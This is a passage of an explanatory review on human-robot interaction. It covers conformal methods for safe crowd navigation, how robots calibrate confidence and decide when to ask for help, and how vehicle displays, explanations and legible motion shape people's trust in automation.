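In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) argue that robots near people need a guarantee for each step instead. Their robot widens its safety margin when the person's behaviour is uncertain and narrows it when the behaviour is clear. A per-step guarantee is stronger, but small risks still add up over a long journey.

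### When caution stops the robot

A robot that allows for every movement people might make may find no safe way forward. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing-robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements. Trautman and Krause traced the problem to planners that predict people's movements as if the robot were not there, although people in real crowds usually make room for one another.

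In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of too much caution in simulated crowds of 4 to 12 pedestrians. When the robot moved against a flow of eight people, a planner using an older adaptive conformal method rarely collided but never reached its goal in time. It averaged 102 seconds, compared with 39 for CoCoNav. In another crowd of eight, the older method made the robot loop back on itself and change speed repeatedly. A planner that reacted only to people's current positions was not cautious enough and collided in every run against the flow.

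CoCoNav first plans a path, treating the conformal bounds as preferences, then checks whether the path satisfies them. If it doesn't, the robot tries alternatives such as slowing, waiting or turning, and brakes if none passes. The researchers compared this with two simpler designs in a crowd of eight people moving in all directions.

| Planner | Average closest distance | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
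| Bounds enforced with heavy penalties | 0.65 m | 46.8 s |
| Bounds as preferences, no check | 0.52 m | 26.8 s |
| Bounds as preferences, then a check | 0.56 m | 28.8 s |

The check added two seconds and increased clearance by 4 centimetres. The extra clearance may not be a real improvement, because clearance varied by about as much between runs. Across all the crowds, CoCoNav reached its goal in at least 80% of runs and collided in at most 10%. But each condition had only ten trials, so even a condition with no collisions could still have a true collision rate as high as one in four.

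CoCoNav's guarantee is also weakest in difficult crowds. It limits how often, on average, the robot comes too close to people, but the limit rises each time the robot fails to detect a pedestrian or finds no action that passes the check. Even braking may fail the check, since a person can walk into a stationary robot.

Robots also lose time when they treat every surprise as a danger. If a forecast ignores the robot's effect on pedestrians, a person who steps aside to let the robot pass defies the forecast but makes the situation safer. In *Learning When to Adapt*, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to estimate which pedestrians were responding to it. The robot moved more efficiently around those pedestrians and stayed cautious around the rest. Its paths were on average 16.7% shorter across five kinds of simulated crowd than those of a robot that assumed nobody would make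 room.

This approach introduces a more dangerous kind of mistake, because a robot that wrongly decides someone will yield may move into that person's path. In crowds where nobody responded to the robot, its estimates were wrong 12.6% of the time, and it collided in 4.5% of runs. Estimation was harder with recordings of real people around a moving robot, where accuracy averaged 73% across two groups, those who avoided the robot and those who did not. At that accuracy, it seems safer to let the estimate change the robot's speed or route only while the robot still has room to stop.

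There is still little evidence from real crowds. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) tested a small wheeled robot outdoors among sparse and dense crowds, and Guo and colleagues ran their system on a four-legged robot. But the main comparisons by Fisac, Hu, Guo and their colleagues used recorded or simulated people, so they do not show how someone responds to a robot whose caution keeps changing. A robot that slows for every unexpected step may be hard to predict, which may lead people to avoid it or intervene when they don't need to. Smoother changes in speed would help, but the robot must still be able to brake hard when someone steps in front of it.

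## How a robot decides to ask for help

A robot can be unsure about its own task as well as about the people around it. A kitchen robot might not know which of two bowls to put in the microwave, or whether its gripper has a firm hold on a glass. It can ask a person to decide, guide it or act for it instead of guessing. Such a help request interrupts someone and needs an answer, whereas a driver can ignore a confidence display in a car. The robot needs to ask often enough for people to prevent its mistakes, but not so often that it wastes their time.

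A robot's decision to ask for help usually starts from system confidence, its estimate of how likely it is to perform its task correctly. Many robots estimate this badly.

### Why raw probabilities mislead

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. One such model, OpenVLA, describes each small movement with seven values, such as how far to turn the wrist. For each of the seven, it assigns a probability to every possible value and picks the most likely one. The average probability of the seven chosen values is a simple measure of the model's confidence.

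*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tests whether such measures are calibrated. A calibrated robot succeeds in 80% of the trials in which it reports 80% confidence. To measure the error, researchers group trials by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. Suppose a robot reports 90% confidence in 50 trials and succeeds in 35, then reports 60% in another 50 and succeeds in 30. The gaps are 20 points and 0, so the expected calibration error is 10 points on average across the 100 trials.

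The model's probabilities can mislead because it is trained to copy demonstrated movements. A high probability means that a movement resembles what a demonstrator would have done next, not that the task will succeed. After knocking over a wine bottle, a robot may still assign a very high probability to its next arm movement. In Zollo and Zemel's simulations, OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. A robot might therefore do better to hover over a fragile object and look again before estimating its chance of success.

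Rewording the instruction can improve a model's calibration. Zollo and Zemel gave each model 20 versions of the same instruction, such as "grab the mug" for "pick up the coffee cup", and averaged its confidence across them. This cut OpenVLA's expected calibration error by up to about 40%. They also propose correcting the model's confidence separately for each of the seven values that make up an action, because the gripper opens and closes in nearly every demonstration but large turns of the wrist may be rare.

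To decide when to ask for help, a robot needs resolution as well as good calibration. Its confidence, like a person's trust, should be lower before a failure than before a success. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) measured how often OpenVLA was less confident in a failed attempt than in a successful one. The model's raw confidence scored 0.45, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. After further training on successful and failed attempts, the score rose to 0.73.

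The extra training also changed how the robot moved, and its average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. A small separate program that read the original model's internal signals scored 0.64 and did not change the robot's movements. All 100 test cases were simulated, and with so few, the difference between the two approaches could be due to chance. The separate program seems safer until a larger test compares them.

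### Conformal prediction step by step

Another approach is to treat the probabilities as unreliable and use past cases to decide how far to trust them. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this for robots that plan with a large language model. Its system, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, which other researchers have used to bound predictions of people's movements.

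Suppose someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The robot's language model generates four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The software then prompts the model to choose the right option and uses the probability the model gives each letter as that option's score. Scoring single letters avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length.

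Before the robot starts work, its engineers collect past cases and label the correct option in each. For every case, they calculate one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct option. A high result means the model assigned that option a low probability.

With 99 cases and a 10% error target, the cut-off is the 90th smallest result, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. Suppose this cut-off is 0.75. In a new case, the robot keeps every option whose result is 0.75 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.25.

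| Option | Probability | One minus probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| B: metal bowl in the microwave | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| C: plastic bowl in the sink | 0.08 | 0.92 | No |
| D: metal bowl in the sink | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |
| E: an option not listed here | 0.02 | 0.98 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person meant. If the model had given A a probability of 0.80, only A would have passed and the robot would have acted. The robot also asks for help if no option passes.

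The method works because a new case from the same mix is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of old and new results. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct option passes. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then asks for help more often. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with the language model PaLM-2L and would have needed it in 86% with GPT-3.5.

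### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that the robot will keep the correct option in at least 90% of cases. If the person always answers correctly, the robot will also end up with the right plan at least 90% of the time. The guarantee does not apply separately to the robot's unaided decisions, which could be wrong more than 10% of the time. If the robot asks in 70 of 100 cases and acts alone in 30, all ten permitted errors could fall among those 30, making a third of its unaided decisions wrong.

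The 90% is also an average over different kinds of instruction. Suppose 80% of instructions are clear and 20% are vague, and the robot keeps the right option for 97% of the clear ones and 62% of the vague ones. Its average is 90%, which meets the target. If it then moves to a home where half the instructions are vague, its average falls to about 80%, but its cut-off stays the same and the method gives no warning. To restore the guarantee, engineers would need to collect and label new cases from that home.

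A set of 99 past cases could also, by chance, produce a cut-off that is too lenient. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a slightly stricter cut-off, so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the sets they might have collected. Labelling took about an hour and a half for tasks with one decision and four hours for tasks with several.

Tasks with several steps need another adjustment, because the risk of a mistake adds up with each decision. KnowNo scores each past task by the step where the model gave the correct option the lowest probability, so that the guarantee applies to the whole task.

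Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a simulated person's preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with a simpler method that adds options, most likely first, until the probabilities the model assigns them sum to a chosen total. They set that total so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

| | Sorting: task success | Sorting: steps with a request | Kitchen: task success | Kitchen: tasks with a request |
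|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 76% | 67% |
| Simpler method | 72% | 72% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asks | 38% | 0% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo achieved about the same success with fewer requests for help, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials, so its user would have had to stay nearby. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces requests further by fine-tuning the language model for use with conformal prediction.

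In the kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time, above its 85% target, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot perceives the objects correctly and can carry out the plan it chooses, so it does not cover failures such as dropping a bowl after choosing the right one.

### Noticing trouble during a movement

Movement failures, such as dropping a bowl, rarely result from a choice between five options. A gripper may drift off target gradually, over hundreds of small commands. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small program to detect such problems from the uncertainty in a vision-language-action model's output.

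The model, π0-FAST, generates each short stretch of movement as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text from pieces of words. For each token, the program records how widely the probability is spread across the possible tokens, how unlikely the chosen token was, and separate estimates of the uncertainty due to ambiguity in the situation and to gaps in what the model has learned. It reads these four measures in token order, so it can respond to patterns such as steadily rising uncertainty when it decides whether the robot should continue or ask for help.

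Karli and colleagues trained one version on step-by-step labels from an expert, who marked each step that did not advance the task. They trained another only on whether the whole attempt succeeded. They compared both with a conformal threshold on average uncertainty, set to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. The robot arm worked in a toy kitchen, first in familiar arrangements and then with objects moved or replaced. The table compares each method with the expert's labels.

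| | Familiar: needed requests made | Familiar: requests that were needed | Altered: needed requests made | Altered: requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on every step | 78% | 80% | 43% | 73% |
| Trained on outcomes only | 19% | 85% | 10% | 71% |
| Conformal threshold | 82% | 32% | 75% | 45% |

In the familiar kitchen, the conformal threshold met its target, but two out of three of its requests were unnecessary. The program trained on every step made almost as many of the needed requests with far fewer interruptions. When the kitchen changed, however, that program missed more than half of the steps that needed help. This failure is dangerous because a person who is used to a robot that asks when it is in trouble will take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

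The conformal threshold also fell slightly below its target in the altered kitchen. With another threshold, which the researchers had calibrated on the outcomes of whole attempts, the robot went from making 76% of the needed requests to making 10%.

The program trained on every step averaged 7.1 requests for help per failed attempt and 0.7 per successful one. The version trained on outcomes averaged 1.6 and 0.1, and its first request in a failed attempt came later. Karli and colleagues scored the timing of the requests, but not whether a person's help would have rescued the task. They acknowledge that the labels also depended on judgement, since experts can disagree about whether a movement advances a task.

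### Asking a question or asking for a hand

A robot may need a short answer, such as which bowl to use, or it may need someone to guide its arm because it cannot grip the bowl. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built a system to tell these cases apart.

The robot generates ten possible movements, and a learned simulator predicts the result of each. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes the results in words and judges which match the instruction. The options always include "none of the above". Conformal prediction then narrows the options. If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to correct its movement by remote control and learns from the correction.

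The judging model was overconfident, particularly when all ten movements led to the same result. Suppose a user says, "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and every movement puts it in the right-hand hole. The model tends to approve the movements without accounting for the chance that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it first list the user's possible intentions, with a probability for each, and then judge the options separately under each intention. If it gives a 10% chance that the user is left-handed, "none of the above" gets a probability of about 10% instead of almost zero.

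The researchers calibrated the system on 80 pairs of scenes and instructions, with a target of 85%. In one test, the robot had to put a cup into one of two bins, given 20 vague instructions such as "move the cup to a bin".

| Result with vague instructions | Overconfident system | System that can ask | After learning from corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup in the right place | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
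| Acted and failed | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correctly asked for physical help | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Stopped for help it did not need | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Most of the benefit of asking came from avoiding failures. After learning from corrections, the robot succeeded more often but no longer asked for physical help, and it failed in four trials instead of two. The difference in failures is too small to be sure of, but it is a reason to recheck whether a robot still asks for help after every round of training.

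People intervened during 6% of the robot's steps in the cup task, compared with 10% when a person watched and chose when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several copies of its control software disagreed. For inserting a block into a hole, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. The comparison counts each question as a single step, which probably understates how much a question interrupts someone, but it also leaves out the effort of watching continuously, which a robot that asks for help makes unnecessary. The guarantee assumes that the simulator's predictions and the written descriptions of them are correct.

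### When asking is worth the cost

An error target alone doesn't reflect how harmful a mistake would be or how busy the person is. Suppose the designer assigns a penalty of 50 to a failure and 2 to asking for help, and the robot succeeds 90% of the time alone and 97% with help.

Expected cost alone = 0.10 × 50 = 5

Expected cost with help = 2 + 0.03 × 50 = 3.5

The robot should ask for help even though it is 90% likely to succeed alone. If help raised its success rate only to 93%, the total cost with help would be 5.5, and the robot should carry on alone. It should also carry on alone if the person is so busy that an interruption costs 5, because the total cost with help would then be 6.5. The decision depends on both the robot's confidence and how much the person would improve its chance of success. Where one person answers requests from many robots, the cost of asking also includes the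 time the other robots spend waiting.

People give wrong answers too. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has just failed and must choose a repair. It assumes that a person's answer is correct 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. The expected costs, with a question priced at 3, are:

| Chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right | Cost of acting | Cost of asking |
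|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 4.8 |

The robot should ask when its diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. If the penalty for asking is only 1, the threshold rises to 82%, and if the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

This calculation also shows how poor calibration can lead a robot to act when it should ask. A robot that reports 80% confidence when its diagnoses are right 40% of the time will act, with an average loss of 7.0, when asking would have reduced the loss to 5.4.

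Some researchers reduce the trade-off to a single score. *PACT* (2026) divides the share of steps on which the robot gives the right assistance by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks a question at every other step scores 0.60, while one that is right 75% of the time and never asks scores 0.75. That ranking may suit a robot that hands over kitchen utensils, but it would be a poor guide for one that handles medicines, because the score counts every mistake equally.

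The person may also refuse. The robot in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) estimates how likely someone is to help and divides the work accordingly. If the estimate is too high, the robot relies on the person too much, and if it is too low, the robot attempts steps it is bad at. In one session, two refusals in a row cut the estimate to 5%. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. A robot that treats unwillingness as a fixed trait could stop asking someone who was only busy or didn't see why it needed help.

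### A robot that learned when to ask

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned policy for help requests on a real robot. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, as it explored an outdoor area. They followed it on a map and could place waypoints to guide it out of trouble. At the same time, they had to check each object the robot detected and accept or reject it.

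Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one, the robot never sent alerts. In another, it followed a fixed rule and sent an alert if it had moved less than 4 centimetres for more than 12 seconds, or if the explored area had not grown for 10 seconds. In the remaining session, the learned policy chose when to send alerts.

The policy learned from records of 134 simulated missions. It uses the robot's recent movement, the growth of the explored area, the time since the last alert and a map of nearby obstacles to estimate the long-term value of asking for help and of continuing alone. During training, it also predicted how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person stepped in. These predictions teach it to ask when the robot is stuck and a person's intervention is likely to help.

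During training, the policy earned a reward when the explored area grew, with a large bonus if the growth followed an alert and an intervention. It lost a point if the intervention achieved nothing, or if nobody responded to an alert and the robot made progress anyway. It gained a point if nobody responded and the robot stayed stuck. The reward therefore penalised useless requests but did not account for the attention each request took from a person.

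The researchers replayed 40 situations in simulation, with and without a person's intervention. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more when the person intervened, which suggests that the help caused at least some of the progress that followed.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
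| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time to recover after an alert (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored 14% more and sent 37% fewer alerts with the learned policy than with the fixed rule. People also reported a significantly lower workload. The difference in recovery time was not statistically significant.

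The learned policy mostly removed alerts that did not lead to progress. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that these fell from about 9 per session with the fixed rule to about 4 with the learned policy, while alerts that led to progress fell only from about 8 to about 7.

These are strong results for a small study, because the researchers trained the policy only in simulation and it still worked on a real robot with real people. However, they tested only one kind of task in one environment. They also compared the policy with more sophisticated alternatives only in simulation, so the experiment with people does not show how much of the gain depended on this method.

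### Predictable rules and well-timed requests

Participants' trust in the robot, measured with Muir's questionnaire, did not differ significantly between the three sessions, even though the robot explored more and interrupted less with the learned policy. With 20 people, the study could have missed a modest difference. Participants may also have had little reason to change their ratings, because the robot's navigation software was the same throughout. Someone who judged the robot by how often it got stuck could reasonably have given it the same rating each time.

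Trust was slightly higher with the fixed rule, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this was because its alerts matched what people could see. Participants said they mainly watched for the robot stopping, slowing down or returning to areas it had already covered. An alert that always follows a visible stop is easy to understand, even if it comes late or isn't needed.

The difference is not significant, so it is weak evidence for this explanation. But the idea matters for calibration, because people also learn from a robot's silence. With the fixed rule, a supervisor who has heard nothing can infer that the robot has moved and covered new ground recently. With the learned policy, silence may mean that the robot is doing well, or that it is stuck and the policy predicts that a person's help would achieve little. A supervisor busy with other work cannot tell which. This is a version of the trade-off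 Lee and See described between automation that performs well and automation whose abilities people can judge.

A robot could combine the two approaches by using the learned policy to decide when to ask, but always sending an alert after a fixed time without progress. It could also give a short reason, such as "blocked on the left". The fixed limit would bring back some unnecessary alerts, so researchers would need to test whether people supervise better with it. They would need to record both trust ratings and whether people notice the robot's failures when it does not ask for help.

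## Showing people the machine's confidence and intentions

Besides asking for help, a machine can show people how confident it is, what it perceives, or what it will do next. For example, a car approaching roadworks could show a falling confidence gauge, outline the cones it has detected, or draw the path it is about to follow. A driver who sees the gauge fall knows to watch the road but not what to look for. With outlines or a path, the driver can see that the car has not detected a particular cone or is about to drive into the cones.

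### Gauges, steps and alerts

A continuous gauge can show small changes in confidence, but drivers have to keep looking at it to notice them. A stepped display has only a few levels, and the car can sound a tone when the level changes. A single alert is the easiest to understand, but it cannot show how low the car's confidence is.

In 2013, Helldin and colleagues tested a seven-bar display with 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself through snow, and one group saw the bars, which showed how uncertain it was that the car could keep driving itself. These drivers took over faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less. Helldin and colleagues interpreted this as better calibration, which is plausible for a car in snow. On a clear day, however, the same lower trust could be undertrust, so a fuller test has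 to vary the conditions.

In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested a display of the car's confidence with 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car. They varied the fog in four steps while participants did a search task on a tablet. For one group, the instrument panel showed a heart that beat 50 times a minute in clear air and 140 in thick fog, and the panel flashed red whenever the rate rose. Near the end, in thick fog, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

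| | With the heartbeat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust as the fog thickened | Fell | No clear change |
| Shortest time to collision after the request | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Time to first reaction | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |

The difference in reaction time was not statistically significant, so the main benefit was a smoother manoeuvre with more room to spare. Drivers with the heartbeat also shifted their attention in advance. When the fog thickened, the share of time they spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points, almost all of it time they had been spending on the tablet. The other group's attention did not change significantly.

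Drivers without the heartbeat could see the same fog, so they seem not to have connected it with the car's abilities. They may not have needed a gauge to make that connection, though. The researchers had introduced the heartbeat to the other group beforehand, and telling everyone that fog impairs the sensors might have had some of the same effect.

The gauge also had drawbacks. Drivers who had it spent about 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover request, reported more effort, and completed fewer search tasks even in clear air. Sound may reduce the need to look. *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving* (Shull, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) compared a three-stage confidence display with sound, a three-stage display without sound, and no feedback. The results suggest that drivers take over better when the display includes sound.

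People also combine a display with what they can see for themselves. *Driver compliance with automation reliability information regarding hazardous environmental circumstances* describes a study in which 199 people read 16 scenarios about someone driving a partially automated car and rated how far they agreed with that driver's decision to switch the automation off. The scenarios varied the automation's reliability indicator (green for reliable, orange for close to its limit), the weather (sunny or wet), the lane markings (clear or blurred) and the road (straight or winding). All four factors affected the ratings, and the pattern varied with people's gender, trust in automated vehicles and experience of them.

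The participants judged another person's decision on paper, so the study does not show how they would drive. It does raise a design question, because drivers need to know what the indicator covers to decide whether to allow for rain themselves. A driver who sees an orange light and then becomes more cautious because of the rain is right to do so if the indicator ignores rain, but counts the rain twice if the indicator already accounts for it.

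### When the display is wrong

A confidence display helps only as far as it reflects the machine's real performance. Suppose a car fails on 10 of 100 stretches of road, and two displays each warn on 20 of the 100.

| | Display that tracks performance | Display that warns at random |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the 20 stretches with a warning | 9 | 2 |
| Failures on the 80 stretches without a warning | 1 | 8 |

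A driver who pays more attention after a warning will be ready for nine of the ten failures with the first display, but only two with the second. The second display may even be worse than none if the lack of a warning encourages the driver to look away.

Even the better display gives 11 warnings that are not followed by a failure, and drivers may start to ignore its warnings. Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues looked for this "cry wolf" effect among 34 volunteers in *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (2016). The 32-minute simulated motorway drive included 16 stretches where the car might drift out of its lane. A notice told the driver to be especially vigilant but did not ask them to take over. For some drivers, a failure followed every notice, while for others a failure followed a smaller share of them.

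Drivers were least likely to take over before the car drifted when the notices were often wrong and the drivers could not see why the car was drifting. Some of them also responded later. Fewer drivers responded late when every notice was right. The study divided 34 people among eight combinations of conditions, about four in each, so the results are more a reason for concern than a reliable measure of the effect.

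Drivers rated the notices as useful and acceptable no matter how often the notices were wrong. A carmaker that relied on customer satisfaction could therefore miss the problem.

Drivers also have trouble judging whether a confidence notice was wrong. A notice that means a one in four chance of failure is accurate if the car fails after a quarter of the notices, but drivers may remember the other three quarters as false alarms. A display that showed the size of the risk could help them tell an accurate notice from a false alarm.

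In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong* (January 2026), Lee and Pitts reported a simulator study in which 20 drivers saw confidence displays that were not always accurate. When the displayed confidence matched the system's reliability, the drivers made more correct decisions about whether to take over and trusted the system more. The higher trust is appropriate because an accurate display gives the driver better information.

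In these experiments, the researchers decided both what the display would show and when the car would fail. The heartbeat display in Kunze and colleagues' study changed with the fog. A production car has to estimate its own confidence, and the models that control robots often do this badly. If a car is wrongly confident that old lane markings are current, its gauge will show high confidence as it steers towards the cones.

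### Showing what the machine has detected

Outlines around detected objects could help with this problem because they do not depend on the car's estimate of its own reliability. A driver who sees a pedestrian without an outline can tell that the car may not have detected them.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. Each driver faced six silent failures, in which the car was heading for a hazard and gave no warning. One group saw coloured boxes projected onto the view ahead, around detected objects. Another saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. In a failure, the display left out the box around the hazard, drew the path through the hazard, or both. The table compares each display with no display.

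| Display | Situation awareness (average 5.2) | Trust (average 45.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.6 higher | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 higher |
| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 higher |

The boxes made drivers feel more aware of the situation but did not significantly change their trust. The path raised trust, although drivers gave their ratings just after the car had failed. During a failure, the path could even show the car heading for the hazard, which was a good reason to trust the car less. Some drivers may have been rating how well the display had helped them, not how well the car had driven. But if they were rating the car, the path increased their trust without any improvement in the car's driving.

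Drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the failures. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they succeeded. More aware drivers succeeded more often, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays help by raising awareness. With only 12 drivers per display, the study could have missed a moderate direct effect. Drivers rated their own awareness after each event, so having just avoided a collision may have raised their ratings.

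Combining the two kinds of information has worked better elsewhere. Gao, Chen and colleagues, in *Trust calibration through perceptual and predictive information of the external context*, found that drivers adjusted their trust to the risk around them only when a panel gave both perceptual and predictive information. What the panel predicts may matter, because a forecast that a cyclist will pull out warns drivers of a danger, whereas a green line mostly shows them that the car has a plan.

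Displays can also reduce undertrust. According to *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026), drivers in complex urban traffic switched the automation off less often when the car showed them what it perceived, and they responded to takeover requests no more slowly. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026) reports a similar effect for people who supervise automated vehicles remotely. Without a visual alert, operators intervened more often, apparently because nothing reassured them that they could leave the vehicle alone. The researchers had expected them to miss more of the situations that required intervention. Fewer interventions are an improvement only if the avoided ones were unnecessary, so studies like these also need to count missed failures.

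### Giving reasons

A machine can also explain why it is doing something. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) had a small humanoid robot give spoken takeover requests to 30 people in a driving simulator. The robot explained what was happening and why on the first drive. A different robot on the second drive said only what was happening, but drivers could ask it for more. Both robots gave half of the drivers only accurate information, while one in three pieces of information given to the other half was false.

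The drivers' trust ratings on the Jian questionnaire did not differ significantly between the accurate and inaccurate robots, or between the two styles of explanation. But when the robot gave brief explanations, drivers obeyed fewer of its takeover requests if its information was unreliable. Accuracy made no significant difference to how often they obeyed when the robot gave full explanations. Taylor and colleagues suggest that full explanations stopped drivers from adjusting their trust to the robot's reliability.

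A simpler explanation for this result is that drivers with inaccurate robots may have learned from experience to obey less. The robot that gave full explanations always came first, so these drivers had already heard false statements for a whole drive before they met the brief one. The result also rests on very few refusals, since drivers obeyed 231 of the 240 requests.

Obedience is also an ambiguous measure of trust. A driver may take over because they trust the robot's message or because they distrust the car's driving. A request can be right even if one of the reasons given for it is false, so refusing it does not necessarily show well-calibrated trust.

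Accuracy had a clearer effect on timing. Drivers took 1.5 seconds to take over with the accurate robots and 2.5 seconds with the inaccurate ones, probably because they checked the road first when the robot was inaccurate. Checking was reasonable, but it used time they might need in an emergency. When the information was unreliable, drivers also reached a top speed about 5 km/h higher after a full explanation than after a brief one. This is weak evidence that reasons can make people more confident even when some of them are wrong.

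These studies support showing people evidence they can check. A driver can compare a box displayed on the windscreen with the street, but cannot quickly check a spoken reason such as "the sensor is blocked". Explanations that drivers cannot check may raise trust whether or not the machine is reliable.

### Motion that reveals its goal

A robot can show its intentions through the way it moves, without any display. In 2013, Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal work it out early.

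The two definitions use opposite conditional probabilities:

Predictable motion: choose the path with the highest P(path | goal)

Legible motion: choose the path with the highest P(goal | path so far), averaged over the movement

The average gives more weight to early moments, because a correct guess is more useful when there is still time to act on it. The robot calculates P(goal | path so far) with the same kind of model that machines use to infer a person's goal, but here the person is guessing the robot's goal from its movement.

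Suppose a robot's hand faces two bottles that stand 20 centimetres apart, with the midpoint between them 40 centimetres straight ahead. The robot wants the right-hand bottle. The predictable path is a straight line. The legible path swings out to the right and then curves back, which makes it about 11% longer. If the observer assumes that the robot prefers short paths, with β = 0.2 and distances in centimetres, the probability they give to the right-hand bottle is:

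| Distance the hand has moved forward | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 20 cm | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Halfway through the movement, someone watching the robot curve to the right is almost certain that it is heading for the right-hand bottle, while someone watching it take a straight path could easily still be wrong. The exaggerated curve works because a robot heading for the left-hand bottle would have little reason to swing right.

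Exaggerating a movement too much makes its goal less clear. In a follow-up study the same year, Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa limited how far a path could depart from what an observer would expect. Larger departures made the goal clearer up to that limit, but beyond it the movement confused people, and they became less confident that they knew the goal. An observer who sees a hand swing far out to one side may reasonably conclude that it isn't reaching for either bottle.

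In 2015, Dragan and colleagues had people work alongside a robot and found that legible motion made the collaboration more fluent than predictable motion did. Legible motion depends on the observer knowing the possible goals and seeing the movement from a useful angle. It also takes more time and space, which are scarce on an assembly line. It makes most sense where a person has to react to the robot's choice, but a worker who has seen the same reach many times may prefer the straight path.

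Legible motion shows where the robot is going but not whether it should go there. It can still help people calibrate their trust, because it exposes a wrong choice sooner. If the robot chooses the wrong bottle, a supervisor watching the curved path has more time to stop it.

### Lights, projections and headsets

Many robots cannot change their path much, so engineers add signals such as lights, which are cheap and visible from across a room. Kim Baraka and Manuela Veloso (2018) put programmable lights on CoBot, a service robot that travelled around university buildings, to show states such as waiting for help. They found that well-designed lights helped people understand what the robot was doing and could make them more cooperative. But a light can have only a few meanings, and people have to learn them, because a blinking amber light could mean that a robot is turning, stuck or about to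 reverse.

A projection on the floor needs less learning. Ravi Chadalavada and colleagues (2015) fitted a robotic forklift with a projector that drew its planned path and the floor space it was about to occupy. People who met the forklift responded to it better when it used the projection. The image shows exactly where not to stand, which is more useful than a light that means "moving". However, bright sunlight, dark floors or stacked pallets could hide it. The forklift must also update the image as soon as it replans, because someone may be standing where the old image showed free space.

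A mixed-reality headset can draw a robot arm's planned movement in the air. Eric Rosen and colleagues (2019) asked 32 people to judge whether an arm's planned movement would hit blocks on a table, using a headset, a flat screen, or no visualization. With the headset, people were 16% more accurate and took 62% less time than with the next best option. However, judging movements was their only task. A worker who is also assembling parts may have trouble seeing them behind the drawn path, and may not want to wear a headset for a whole shift.

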